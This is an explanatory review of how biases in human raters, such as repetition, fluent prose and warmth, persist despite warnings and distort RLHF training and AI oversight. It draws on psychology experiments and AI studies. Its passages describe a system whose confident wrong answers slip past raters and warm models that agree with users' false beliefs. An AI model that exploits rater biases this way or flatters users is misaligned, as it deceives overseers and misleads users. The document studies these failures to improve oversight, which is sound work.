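# Impressions that human raters cannot correct by knowing better, and their effect on AI oversight

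## How ratings train a model, and how to test whether an impression survives correction

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Raters, also called annotators, read a model's answers and record which ones they prefer. Developers train models on these records and rely on similar judgments to check how a finished model behaves. In both cases, they treat a preference for an answer as evidence that the answer is good.

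The assumption holds only roughly. A long answer can seem more thorough than it is, and a confident one more accurate. A *cue* is a feature, such as length or confidence, that shifts a judgment without being what the judgment is about. An *impression* is the judgment a cue produces before any deliberate check. The easiest remedy is to tell raters that the cue misleads. Sometimes that works, but sometimes raters accept the warning, try their best to follow it, and give much the same ratings as before.

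In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper on preventing severe harm from advanced AI, Shah, Irpan and colleagues illustrate misalignment with a system whose confident answers withstand human scrutiny even though it knows they are wrong. One way a wrong answer can get past raters is through a cue they cannot discount. Shah and colleagues expect supervision to get harder as the gap between system and overseer widens, so their plan does not rely on human overseers alone.

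### From a comparison to a trained model

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) divides a standard RLHF run into three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on curated pairs of prompts and responses. Raters then compare outputs for the same prompt, and the developers use those comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any response a single number predicting how much people would like it. Finally, the developers adjust the first model, now called the "policy", so that its responses earn higher numbers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Reward models typically learn from comparisons, though *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) also lists demonstrations, numerical ratings and written critiques as kinds of feedback.

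The step from comparisons to numbers usually goes through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that ties the chance of one response beating another to the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If answers A and B have equal scores, the formula gives a 50% chance that raters choose A. If A scores one point higher, the chance is about 73%. Training works backwards from choices to scores, so if raters choose A over B 73% of the time, the reward model should score A about one point higher. The fit is the same whether they chose A because they checked its facts or because they liked its tone.

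Three quantities are distinct: true quality (whether the answer is correct and useful), the human rating, and the reward model's score, which is a prediction of the human rating. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, make the same separation in their notation, using one symbol for the true reward and another for the learned stand-in. The score can be wrong because the reward model predicts raters badly or because the raters were mistaken about quality. Better modelling helps only with the first problem, since a reward model that predicted biased raters perfectly would reproduce their bias.

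Random mistakes average out over thousands of labels, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk show with simple arithmetic that mistakes leaning in one direction do not. Suppose some condition affects a fifth of all labels and raises the chance of choosing one kind of answer by 15 percentage points. The overall preference moves from 50% to 53%, which the reward model fits as a score gap of about 0.12, and collecting more labels only makes the 53% estimate more precise. Their paper proposes a hypothesis about raters working under emotional strain, and its numbers are illustrations rather than measurements, but the arithmetic holds for any shared bias. Checking that raters agree with one another does not help if they agree because they share the bias.

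Some newer methods skip the reward model. As *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains, they rewrite the reward in terms of the policy and train the policy on preference comparisons. Those comparisons still come from somebody's judgment, so the policy learns directly from any bias in them.

### Measuring the lines and still seeing them as unequal

The Müller-Lyer illusion is the standard example of an impression that persists after correction. It consists of two lines of equal length, with arrowheads that point inward or outward and make one line look longer (Amir and Firestone, 2025, *The Müller-Lyer illusion and the Cultural Byproduct Hypothesis*). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind*, the lines still look unequal even to someone who has just measured them.

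That person now has both a true belief and a false impression. The impression persists, but it does no harm because they can rely on the ruler measurement instead when asked for the lengths.

Raters often have nothing better to go on than their impressions. Someone comparing two explanations of a tax rule may know that polished prose can mislead, but to work out how far it has misled them this time, they must rely on the same judgment that the prose has affected. The line illusion shows only that people can know an impression is wrong and still have it. Experiments are needed to test whether the impression that a paragraph is competent is as hard to correct as the look of a line.

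### What a person needs in order to correct

In 1994 the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke set out the conditions for undoing an unwanted influence on one's own judgment. As Kenyon and Beaulac (2014) restate them in *Critical Thinking Education and Debiasing*, people must notice the influence, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and have enough control and spare mental resources to adjust their response.

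A rater can fail to meet any of these conditions. An answer's length may have affected the score without the rater noticing, or the rater may notice and see no reason to care. The size of the effect is the difficult condition, because even a conscientious rater who knows that long answers get too much credit has no obvious way to tell how many points to take off.

This helps to explain why warnings have had mixed results. In a passage reproduced in Econlib's *overcoming bias* (2010), Wilson and Brekke report that awareness of a bias eliminated it in some studies, changed nothing in others, and led people to correct too little or too much in others still. Their example of overcorrection is priming. People who have had the idea of kindness brought to mind tend to rate a stranger as kinder. If they then realise that the idea was there for arbitrary reasons, they often rate the stranger as *less*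 kind than they normally would.

Kenyon and Beaulac reviewed the evidence on teaching people about biases and were pessimistic about whether it works. They attributed much of the problem to the bias blind spot. A person can accept that people are prone to a bias, themselves included, and still believe that this particular judgment is free of it. Thinking harder may only produce more reasons for the biased judgment. The most effective strategy they found was to consider seriously how things might have been otherwise, but people rarely manage that without prompting.

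What raters learn about a cue determines which of Wilson and Brekke's conditions they can meet. It comes in three kinds:

- A **general warning** states that a system or a cue can mislead, with no reference to the item at hand. It may prompt people to look for an influence. It gives them nothing to calculate with.
- A **specific disclosure** identifies what this system is trying to do, or which cue is at work in this output. That usually settles the direction of the bias and leaves its size open.
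- **Item knowledge** is the correct answer for the very item under judgment. It is the ruler. The rater no longer needs to estimate the bias, since there is a fact to hold the answer against.

Testing raters who know the correct answer gives stronger evidence than testing raters who have only had a general warning about a cue. If the cue still works after a warning, the warning may have been poor. But if it works even on people who have the correct answer in front of them, the impression is stubborn, and weaker kinds of information are unlikely to correct it. Unfortunately, the correct answer is also the information overseers will most often lack when a system knows more than they do.

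Studies also differ in what they measure afterwards. Some ask what people think of the system, for instance whether they trust it. Some record how people rate an output, and others track how far people's own views of the subject move. A reader who learns that a chatbot's makers built it to persuade may trust it less, rate its argument lower, and still finish closer to its position. Only the rating enters RLHF, so a fall in trust is not evidence that the training data improved. For a person taking advice from the system, how far their own view moves may matter most.

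### Crossing the cue with the warning

A fair test needs four groups. Half the participants see outputs with the cue and half see outputs without it, and within each half the experimenter tells some people about the cue and leaves the rest uninformed. The effect of the cue is then the difference between cue and no cue, measured once among the told and once among the untold. Dividing one by the other gives the persistence share:

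persistence share = (cue effect among people told) / (cue effect among people not told)

A share of 1 means that telling people did not reduce the bias, 0.5 means that it halved the bias, and 0 means that it removed the bias. A negative share means that people overcorrected.

Petty, Wegener and White (1998), in *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment*, ran a test of nearly this form. They had 120 students at Ohio State University read a speech in favour of compulsory final-year exams. The speaker had worked at the University of Michigan, a rival, and in an interview he either praised the Ohio State students at Michigan's expense or did the reverse. Just before giving their opinion of the exams, half the students read a request not to let factors outside the speech, such as their opinion of the speaker, influence them. Because the request named the cue, it was closer to a specific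 disclosure than to a general warning. Average support for the exams, on a standardised scale, was as follows.

| | Likable speaker | Dislikable speaker | Effect of the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not told | 0.18 | −0.35 | 0.53 |
| Told | −0.07 | 0.23 | −0.30 |

The persistence share is −0.30 divided by 0.53, or about −0.57. This figure is rough because the effect among the students who were not told was only marginally significant, and because a dislikable speaker is not quite the same as the absence of a likable one. A cautious reading is that the request eliminated the speaker's advantage and may have reversed it.

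Without the column for the dislikable speaker, the table would show only a drop from 0.18 to −0.07, which is too small to be statistically significant. A researcher with only those two groups would have concluded that the request did little. A missing comparison group can also make an ineffective correction look successful. If a warning lowered all ratings by one point, whether or not the answer had the cue, a researcher who studied only answers with the cue would conclude that the warning worked. But the true persistence share would be 1, and a reward model trained on the comparisons would not change, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between two scores. Without a group that never saw the cue, a researcher cannot calculate the cue effects that are divided to get the persistence share.

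The same experiment shows why the choice of outcome matters. Students also rated the quality of the speaker's arguments on an 11-point scale, which is closer to a rater's job than giving their view of the exams. The likable speaker's arguments averaged 6.90 and the dislikable speaker's 6.00, and Petty and colleagues found no sign that the request made a difference. Students who had corrected their view of the exams apparently still rated the likable speaker's arguments higher.

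A second, smaller experiment with 56 students illustrated two more of Wilson and Brekke's conditions. When the exams were likely to affect the students themselves and they had little else to keep in mind, the speaker's likability made almost no difference unless they were asked to be unbiased. That request made the *dislikable* speaker more persuasive, because the students corrected for a bias they expected but did not have. (A persistence share is useless in such a case because it divides by a number close to zero, so only the raw differences are informative.) Midway through data collection, Michigan beat Ohio State's unbeaten football team, and the researchers analysed the later sessions separately. Students in those sessions reported making less effort to set aside their feelings about the speaker, whether or not they had been asked to. The request had no effect on the views of these students,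 who had the information but did not care to use it.

### Why half a correction may not be enough

In most of psychology, a warning that halved a bias would count as a good result. In training, it may leave most of the damage in place, because the last stage of RLHF magnifies differences in reward. With the penalty for drifting included, the ideal trained policy has a known form, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* gives as:

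trained policy ∝ starting policy × exp(reward / β)

Training multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes β as the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. As β approaches zero, the output concentrates on the available answers with the highest reward.

In an invented example, a prompt has two possible answers that are equally good and equally common at the start, but one carries a cue that raters like. If the cue adds 4β to the reward, training makes that answer e⁴, or about 55, times as common as the other, and its share of the output rises from 50% to about 98%. If a warning halves the bias (a persistence share of 0.5), the cue adds 2β, and the answer is about 7.4 times as common as the other and still makes up about 88% of the output. The warning would have to remove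 about 95% of the bias to hold the answer to 55% of the output.

A bias of 4β can also reflect only a slight preference among raters. Lamparth and colleagues set β to 0.02 in one of their training runs, which makes 4β a reward gap of 0.08. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap corresponds to raters choosing the cued answer 52% of the time, a bias that few experiments on raters could detect.

The 52% gives only a sense of scale, because real training stops short of the ideal policy and developers often rescale rewards along the way. Quality earns reward too, so the plain answer would earn more than the one with the cue if raters judged it better by more than 4β. The result also depends on the starting policy. If only one answer in ten thousand carried the cue before training, the same factor of 55 would raise its share to about half a percent.

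Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, looked for this amplification in real reward models, using agreement with a user's false belief as the cue. For each prompt they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the endorsing responses had the higher average score. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one that scored best, as a simple substitute for training. Choosing from more answers increased agreement with the user's error on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and reduced it on the rest. Because the experiment began with finished reward models, it cannot show how much of their preference for agreement came from the people whose judgments trained them.

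## Familiar and fluent statements judged true by people who know better

People are more likely to believe a statement they have seen or heard before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is fluency, the ease with which a person processes something. A sentence is easier to process the second time, and readers take that ease as a sign that it is true. Researchers have tried many ways to correct the effect, from a general warning to the correct answer, so it is a good test of how hard it can be to correct a reader's impression of a text.

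Jalbert, Schwarz and Newman (2020), in *Only Half of What I'll Tell You is True*, ran a typical experiment with 220 students. The students first read 36 obscure trivia claims for five seconds each, such as the claim that walruses use their tusks mainly for mating. Half the claims were true. Three to six days later, the students saw the same 36 claims mixed with 36 new ones and rated each on a six-point scale from "definitely false" to "definitely true". Each claim was repeated for half the students and new to the other half, so the claims themselves could not explain a difference in ratings. The illusory truth effect is the gap between the average ratings of repeated and new claims.

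Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. People rated repeated statements as truer than new ones by 0.37 standard deviations, after a correction for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. The effect is small by the usual conventions, but it also occurs with rumours, opinions and marketing claims. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people statements up to 27 times and found that perceived truth increased with the number of repetitions. According to *The illusory certainty*, people also feel surer of their judgments about repeated statements, whether or not the statements are true, so a rater's confidence is a poor safeguard against the effect.

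### Knowing the answer and not using it

Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) found in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* that repetition made statements more believable even to people who knew better. For example, reading twice that the Atlantic is the largest ocean can make the claim more believable to someone who knows it is the Pacific. Researchers had long assumed that repetition works only on people who do not know the answer. Fazio and colleagues measured knowledge using norms, which record how many people in an earlier sample could answer a question, and a test that each participant took after the experiment. They called the failure to draw on stored facts "knowledge neglect".

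Schmidt and Heck (2026), in *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, extended the design in three experiments. In the first, the "known" statements were ones that people in an earlier study had judged correctly 89% of the time. For the "unknown" statements the figure was 52%, barely better than a coin toss. Averaged over the three experiments, participants answered "true" this often:

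| | New | Repeated | Effect of repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown, false | 41% | 51% | 9 points |
| Known, false | 21% | 31% | 10 points |
| Unknown, true | 53% | 61% | 9 points |
| Known, true | 77% | 81% | 4 points |

Knowledge halved the share of new falsehoods that people accepted, but repetition raised acceptance of falsehoods by about ten points, whether they concerned known or unknown facts. If responses to the known statements show how people respond once they have learned the answer, the persistence share for falsehoods is about 1. This is an imperfect substitute, because some participants will not have known the "known" facts, and they may account for part of the ten-point increase.

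Firm opinions do not seem to protect people either. According to *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, people who accept climate science also find sceptical claims more believable after a second reading. Brashier, Umanath and colleagues (2017) found one encouraging exception in *Competing cues*, where older adults relied on their knowledge when fluent statements contradicted it.

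### Whether fluency overrides knowledge or fills in for it

People might consult their knowledge first and fall back on fluency only when they find nothing. Or they might go by fluency first and consult their knowledge only when fluency has not already settled the matter. Fazio and colleagues turned each account into a model with three probabilities. K is the chance that a person retrieves the right answer, F is the chance that they rely on fluency and so answer "true", and G is the chance that they guess "true" when they have neither to go on. For a false statement, the chance of a "true" answer is:

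Knowledge first: (1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]

Fluency first: F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

Suppose that K is 0.8, G is 0.5, and repetition raises F from 0 to 0.2. Both models predict that people accept a new falsehood 10% of the time. Repetition raises this to 12% if knowledge comes first and to 28% if fluency does.

Fazio and colleagues' data fitted the fluency-first model, not the knowledge-first model. The table above shows the kind of pattern that is hard to explain with the knowledge-first model, since repetition added 4 points to known truths and 10 to known falsehoods. If knowledge came first, and people knew true and false statements equally well, repetition would add the same number of points to both.

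Shechter and Klauer (2025), in *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect*, argue that the mistake is to assume equal knowledge of true and false statements. A true statement closely resembles the fact in memory, which helps the reader recall it, while a false statement resembles it less and also requires the reader to notice the mismatch. They add that the 2015 criteria for knowledge were generous. A falsehood counted as "known" if 60% of the norming sample had answered correctly, and the individual test showed the true and false versions together, which made the right one easier to spot.

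Schmidt and Heck found that the knowledge-first model fits the 2015 data well if it allows for this difference. With this model, they estimated that people retrieved the answer for 68% of the known truths but only 26% of the known falsehoods (with a wide margin of error, from 5% to 48%). On this reading, many participants who "knew better" could pick out the right answer in a test but did not think of it when they read the falsehood.

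Shechter and Klauer then ran two experiments of their own. The first, with 198 people, included falsehoods so implausible that nearly everyone should have been able to reject them. Repetition still made people accept these more often. The standardised effect was 0.17, compared with 0.25 for plausible falsehoods, which gives a persistence share of about two thirds. The results fitted the knowledge-first model but not the fluency-first model.

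In the second experiment, 126 students in Freiburg read a hint before each statement, and it stayed on the screen while they judged the statement. For example, before deciding whether a helicopter is an aeroplane without an engine, a student might read that helicopters require fuel while gliders do not. Other hints were irrelevant. The helpful hints made the students much more accurate but did not measurably reduce the effect of repetition, which was small for false statements anyway. The knowledge-first model again did better than its rival, though this time neither fitted well. By contrast, Schmidt and Heck's three experiments somewhat favoured the view that repetition makes people worse at telling true from false, but they could not rule out a knowledge-first model with unequal knowledge.

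The dispute matters for the design of rating tasks. If raters consult their knowledge before relying on fluency, the designer's main job is to bring the right answer to mind, after which fluency has little effect. But raters who rely on fluency first may never consult the right answer, even when they know it.

### Warnings before and after the first reading

Nadarevic and Aßfalg (2016), in *Unveiling the truth*, disclosed the specific cue by explaining the effect to participants, and asked them to prevent it. In the first experiment, they also told the warned participants to consider whether each statement had appeared earlier. The warning made no significant difference. Only 17 of the 31 people whose strategies they list had considered repetition, and most of the others had relied on plausibility or background knowledge, or had thought for longer. The second experiment added reminders and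 comprehension questions. This time the warning reduced the effect without eliminating it, and the researchers found no evidence of overcorrection.

In *Untersuchungen zur zeitlichen Stabilität und zur Vermeidbarkeit der Wahrheitsillusion* (Calio, 2019), a dissertation from Düsseldorf, participants who were warned and offered money for accuracy still showed part of the illusory truth effect. Model estimates indicated that the warning made people rely on fluency less often but did not help them retrieve more knowledge. In two further experiments that tested the same people twice, susceptibility on one occasion barely predicted susceptibility on the next. This makes it hard to select resistant raters, at least with the usual tests.

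Jalbert and colleagues gave some students a much simpler warning before the first list, telling them that half the statements were false but not mentioning repetition. Across their three experiments, the effect was more than twice as large without such a warning, which puts the persistence share below 0.5. A warning given only before the final ratings had no detectable influence. The early warning probably made people read more sceptically and so form a weaker impression, while the late warning left them to correct an impression they already had.

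The standard instructions in many illusory truth experiments tell participants that some statements are false. Jalbert and colleagues point out that this acts as a warning, so the results understate how strongly repetition affects people who haven't been warned. The warning also complicates any persistence share calculated from such a study, because the supposedly uninformed group has received it too.

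Navarrete, Lorenzoni and Vespignani (2026), in *Warning and contextual mechanisms in the illusory truth effect*, tested the early warning again in an online experiment at the University of Padua. It lowered the ratings of repeated statements but not those of new ones, as a successful correction should. Their next two experiments mixed the obscure statements with others that were blatantly true or blatantly false. People rated both repeated and new statements higher when the others were blatantly true. A shift that affects both would do little to help a reward model trained on comparisons.

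The meta-analysis is less favourable to warnings. Ye and colleagues found an average effect of 0.34 in studies that warned people before the first reading and 0.44 in studies that did not, but the difference was not significant once they controlled for other features of the studies. They suggest that a warning adds little when participants are already judging truth. Comparisons between studies are weaker evidence than random assignment within one, so the experiments by Jalbert and by Navarrete are the better guide to whether an early warning can work. The evidence is consistent for general warnings given just before the final ratings, where the average effect was 0.38 with a warning and 0.37 without.

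### Judging accuracy on the first reading

Asking people to judge the truth of each statement when they first see it reduces the effect of repetition more than warning them does. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, used claims about products from invented brands, labelled as advertising, as scientific studies or not at all. In one experiment, 527 people read 60 claims without rating them, then rated the truth of those claims and 60 new ones. They rated the repeated claims as truer, and a bright red "Advertising" label on the first reading made no significant difference. In the other experiment, 519 people also rated the truth of each claim on the first reading. They later rated repeated and new claims as about equally true.

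The averages from Ye and colleagues show a similar pattern across the literature:

| At the first reading, participants... | Effect of repetition (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| only read or listened | 0.47 |
| did an unrelated task, such as rating interest | 0.42 |
| judged whether the statement was true | 0.10 |
| received a sign that the statement was false | −0.18 |

The last row is the closest to item knowledge, and there the effect reversed, with people finding repeated statements *less* believable than new ones. The row combines methods that differed in strength. Feedback that a statement was false worked well in the few studies that tried it, while labels alone produced an average effect near zero. To work, a correction may need to be memorable as well as right.

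Bell and colleagues think that people who judge a statement store their verdict with it and sometimes remember that verdict later. That would explain why the protection wears off, and they cite earlier work in which the illusory truth effect returned after a week. It would also mean that a mistaken first verdict carries over to the second judgment. Jalbert and colleagues cite a study in which judging truth early helped only with falsehoods that people had the knowledge to reject. That is hard to reconcile with Bell's result, since nobody could have known anything about the invented brands.

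Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025) found that repetition had a substantially smaller effect when they phrased statements as questions. A question may prompt some checking that a plain assertion does not.

### Smooth lecturers and the feeling of having learned

Besides the effect of repetition on how true a statement seems, a smooth delivery can change how good a teacher seems, which is closer to what raters assess when they judge an explanation. Carpenter, Wilford and colleagues (2013), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, showed students one of two short videos in which an instructor delivered the same script. The instructor stood upright, kept eye contact and spoke without notes in one video, and hunched over the notes and read haltingly in the other. Students who saw the smooth version expected to remember more, but on the test they remembered about as much as the others. Later experiments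 by the same group also found that a fluent lecturer raised students' confidence without improving their learning.

Because the script was identical, the difference in expected learning came from the delivery alone. The students had no warning that delivery could mislead them, so the experiment did not test whether the effect persists when people know about it. It shows why a rater's sense of having understood an answer is a weak measure of how well the answer explains its subject.

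### When fluency is good evidence

One objection is that people are right to trust fluency, since ignoring it altogether would throw away useful information. Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach defended fluency as a basis for judging truth in a 2010 paper. As Bell and colleagues present the case, people mostly keep trustworthy company and seek out reliable news, so a statement they have met before is more likely to be true than a new one. Jalbert and colleagues add that claims are easier to process when they are coherent and fit with what a person already knows.

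Fluency is evidence of truth only to the extent that true statements feel fluent more often than false ones. Suppose true claims feel fluent twice as often as false ones. If a claim has an even chance of being true, the feeling of fluency should raise that chance to two in three. If true and false claims feel fluent equally often, the feeling should change nothing. So trusting fluent statements can be sensible in ordinary life and still mislead people when someone controls how fluent the statements are. Training against human ratings can create this situation because it rewards a model for fluent answers whether they are right or wrong.

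People can sometimes change how they interpret fluency when it no longer indicates truth. Participants did so in *A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth effect* (Unkelbach and Stahl), where, according to Bell and colleagues, the instructions said that every statement in the first list was false. Less extreme conditions may not be enough. When Bell and colleagues varied the share of advertising in the first list from 20% to 60%, the illusory truth effect did not change measurably. An AI system whose answers are mostly right gives users even less reason to stop trusting fluency, though it may be just as fluent when it is wrong.

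### From repeated trivia to AI answers

Most of these studies manipulate repetition and leave the wording alone, whereas a polished AI answer is easy to read because of how it is written, so the two effects may respond differently to correction. Schmidt and Heck note that attempts to make statements more believable through visual contrast have had mixed results. According to Jalbert and colleagues, stressing accuracy works better against the influence of print and colour than against repetition. Prose style might likewise be easier to correct for than familiarity, or it might be harder, because raters can at least ask themselves whether they have seen a sentence before, but they have no such simple way to check how much good prose adds to an argument's appeal.

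The accuracy-focus experiments show that judging a statement's accuracy on the first reading protects a later judgment from the effects of repetition. They do not test whether polished prose sways the first judgment, which is the one annotators usually make. Annotators also do not always judge accuracy. When asked which answer is better overall, they may choose based on tone or layout.

The findings on knowledge carry over more readily. Raters who know a subject may not recall the relevant fact while reading a fluent mistake, and testing their expertise beforehand may overstate how much of it they use. If a developer relies on a warning, the evidence favours giving it before raters read the answers rather than beside the rating buttons.

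The rating task itself can also make a false claim familiar. An annotator comparing several answers to one prompt may read the same false claim in most of them. If the illusory truth effect works there as it does with trivia, this repetition will make the claim seem truer, which puts any answer that gets the fact right at a disadvantage.

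## Warmth taken for honesty and competence

Fluency affects how true a statement seems, but a warm manner can affect many more judgments. People who like a speaker may also think the speaker is more honest, more skilled or even better looking. This is called the halo effect: one favourable trait improves how people judge unrelated traits. For AI oversight, the worry is that raters will think a friendly answer is more accurate than it is.

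### One lecturer filmed twice

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, showed 118 students at the University of Michigan a seven-minute interview with a Belgian psychology instructor who had a fairly strong accent. Half saw a warm version, in which he said class discussion stimulated him. The other half saw a cold version, in which he said he allowed little discussion and gave weekly quizzes because he couldn't trust students to do the reading. The students rated how much they would like him as a teacher, and then how appealing or irritating they found his appearance, mannerisms and accent.

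Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance appealing, and most who saw the cold version found it irritating. His mannerisms divided the groups in the same way. About half of the warm group liked his accent, while the overwhelming majority of the cold group found it irritating. He might simply have smiled more in the warm version, so the researchers showed both videos without sound to another 34 students, who rated his appearance and mannerisms almost identically. (A silent video could not show whether he had softened his accent.)

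The researchers then asked some of the students whether their liking for the instructor had influenced the other ratings, and most said it had not. They asked other students whether his looks, mannerisms and accent had influenced how much they liked him. Those who had seen the cold version said these traits had made them like him less, which reversed cause and effect. Most students kept to their account under further questioning, including one who said, "Before he even began talking, I made my judgment about his appearance."

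In Wilson and Brekke's terms, these students did not notice the influence or know its direction. A student who believed the accent had lowered their opinion of the man might have tried to be fairer to him overall, but would have had no reason to change the accent rating, which was the one that needed correcting.

The experiment did not measure honesty or competence. *When You're Hot, You're Hot!* comes closer to measuring competence. Students told that a lecturer was warm judged him a more effective teacher than students told he was cold. Whether they believed he was a professor of physical education or of social psychology made no difference. For written work, Nisbett and Wilson cite a 1974 experiment by Landy and Sigall in which male students rated an essay much higher if they thought an attractive woman had written it, especially when the essay was poor. The students had the essay in front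 of them and could have judged it on its merits.

### Warnings and rater training

Wetzel, Wilson and Kort (1981) gave people a general warning about the halo effect beforehand, and the effect persisted. One experiment is not much evidence, though, and failing to find an improvement does not prove that the persistence share is 1.

Research on job appraisal suggests that training can reduce halo without making ratings more accurate. Pulakos (1983), in *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, randomly assigned 108 people to training about rating errors, training in accuracy, both or neither, and had them rate people shown on videotape. Training about errors reduced halo but did not change accuracy, while training in accuracy made the ratings more accurate.

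One explanation is that researchers usually measure halo by how similar a person's scores on different qualities are. Raters who learn that similar scores look suspicious can spread them out without knowing which ones were wrong. Similar scores may also be correct, since a capable employee is often good at several parts of a job. *Nature and consequences of halo error*, a critical review, argues that researchers had not separated this true halo from the illusory kind, and proposes a moratorium on using halo measures as outcomes in applied research.

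The same problem would arise when people rate AI answers. Suppose a developer warns annotators about warmth and then finds that their scores for friendliness and accuracy have become less correlated. The annotators could be judging accuracy better, or they could only be trying to make the two scores differ. To find out, the developer would need to include answers already known to be right or wrong.

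### When the halo fades

Some halos fade once people know more about the person they are rating. In *A classic revisited*, students received made-up descriptions of their real psychology instructors as warm or cold. Before students met the instructor, the description strongly affected their ratings of social qualities. After 30 minutes of an introductory lecture, most of the differences had gone. Warmth also did not always suggest competence. In one instructor's larger courses, students who had not yet met the instructor gave higher academic ratings when the description was cold.

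These students could replace a description of the instructor with direct experience. In Nisbett and Wilson's study, the warmth was part of the experience, and seven minutes of it did not help students judge the accent separately. Annotators are in much the same position, because the warmth is in the answer they judge. Reading further gives them more facts to check, but also more of the friendly tone.

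Other traits do not always produce a halo. *Perceptions of Academic Malpractice are not Always Biased by Halo Effects* reports two studies in which people judged attractive students and researchers no more leniently than unattractive ones. The paper suggests that people may now be more aware of such biases and correct for them, but leaves testing this to future work.

*She just doesn't look like a philosopher* (Forgas, 2011) reports an experiment with 246 people in which a good mood increased the halo effect and a bad mood eliminated it. If a warm answer improves a rater's mood, it might also make the rater less critical of its content, though Forgas did not test this.

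### Warm models make more mistakes

Trusting a warm speaker is reasonable if warm speakers are right more often. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) found that models they had trained to be warm were right less often. They define warmth as the degree to which a model's outputs lead users to infer good intentions, and so signal trustworthiness as well as friendliness.

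The researchers started with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 model responses. They instructed GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to rewrite each response to sound warmer, with more empathy, informality and validation, while keeping the meaning and factual accuracy the same. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten responses: GPT-4o itself, two sizes of Llama, Mistral-Small and Qwen-32b. Human raters confirmed that the fine-tuned models sounded warmer.

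The warm models made more mistakes on all four sets of test questions. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, from original error rates of between 4% and 35%. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than these averages.)

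The researchers also added personal remarks or mistaken beliefs to the questions. In one example, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm model sympathises and agrees. The gap between warm and original models depended on what the user had added:

| What the user's message included | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
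|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| Admiration for or deference to the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The last figure comes from an analysis in which the gap on plain questions was 6.8 points. Anger and happiness did not change the gap significantly. The difference in reliability between the warm models and the originals was therefore largest when users were sad or mistaken.

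Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to warmth, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The error rates of these cold models ranged from 3 points higher than the originals to 13 points lower. The warm models also gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length only reduced the average increase in errors from 7.4 to 7.0 points. On standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, the warm models did about as well as the originals, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. A developer relying on such tests could easily miss the problem. Instructing a model to be warm, without fine-tuning it, had similar but weaker and less consistent effects.

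All five models date from 2024, and newer ones may handle the conflict better. Ibrahim and colleagues also note that messages combining an emotional disclosure with a factual question may be rare in practice. Their results show that warmth can reduce accuracy, but they don't show that every friendly model is less accurate.

### Why careful raters can still reward the wrong model

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that human raters may be part of the cause by implicitly rewarding warmth over correctness. Their experiment did not test this, because they trained the models on rewritten text rather than on human ratings. But their figures allow an estimate of how strong a preference for warmth would have to be to do harm.

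Suppose that raters' judgments give a correct answer *c* more points of reward than a wrong one, and a warm answer *w* more points than a plain one. If a warm model is wrong on an extra 7.4% of questions, the average change in reward from switching to it is:

change in reward = w − 0.074 × c

The warm model scores higher overall whenever *w* is above 7.4% of *c*, so raters could care more than ten times as much about correctness as about warmth and still favour the less accurate model. They would nearly always choose the correct answer when only one is right. But on most questions both models are right or both are wrong, and raters would then choose the friendlier answer.

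This assumes that raters notice every mistake. If they notice only half, and count the rest as correct, the threshold falls to 3.7%. If the bonus for warmth began at half the value of correctness, a warning about warmth would have to remove about 85% of it (a persistence share below 0.15) before raters who noticed every mistake favoured the more accurate model.

The calculation compares two finished models and leaves out a third that is both warm and accurate, which would receive the most reward. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as responses from skilled therapists, though they consider it an open question whether this would preserve both qualities. Even if such a model is possible, raters can steer training towards it only to the extent that they notice mistakes.

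### Friendliness and agreement together

*Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025) found that warmth does not simply add to trust. The chatbot that was friendly and also agreed with the user was not the most trusted. In the study, 224 people in the United States each discussed self-driving cars with one of four chatbots built on GPT-4o. Two used warm, enthusiastic language and two used a neutral tone. Within each pair, one gradually shifted its views towards the user's and the other kept to a balanced position. The researchers chose self-driving cars because opinion in an earlier sample was fairly evenly split (45% positive, 40% negative).

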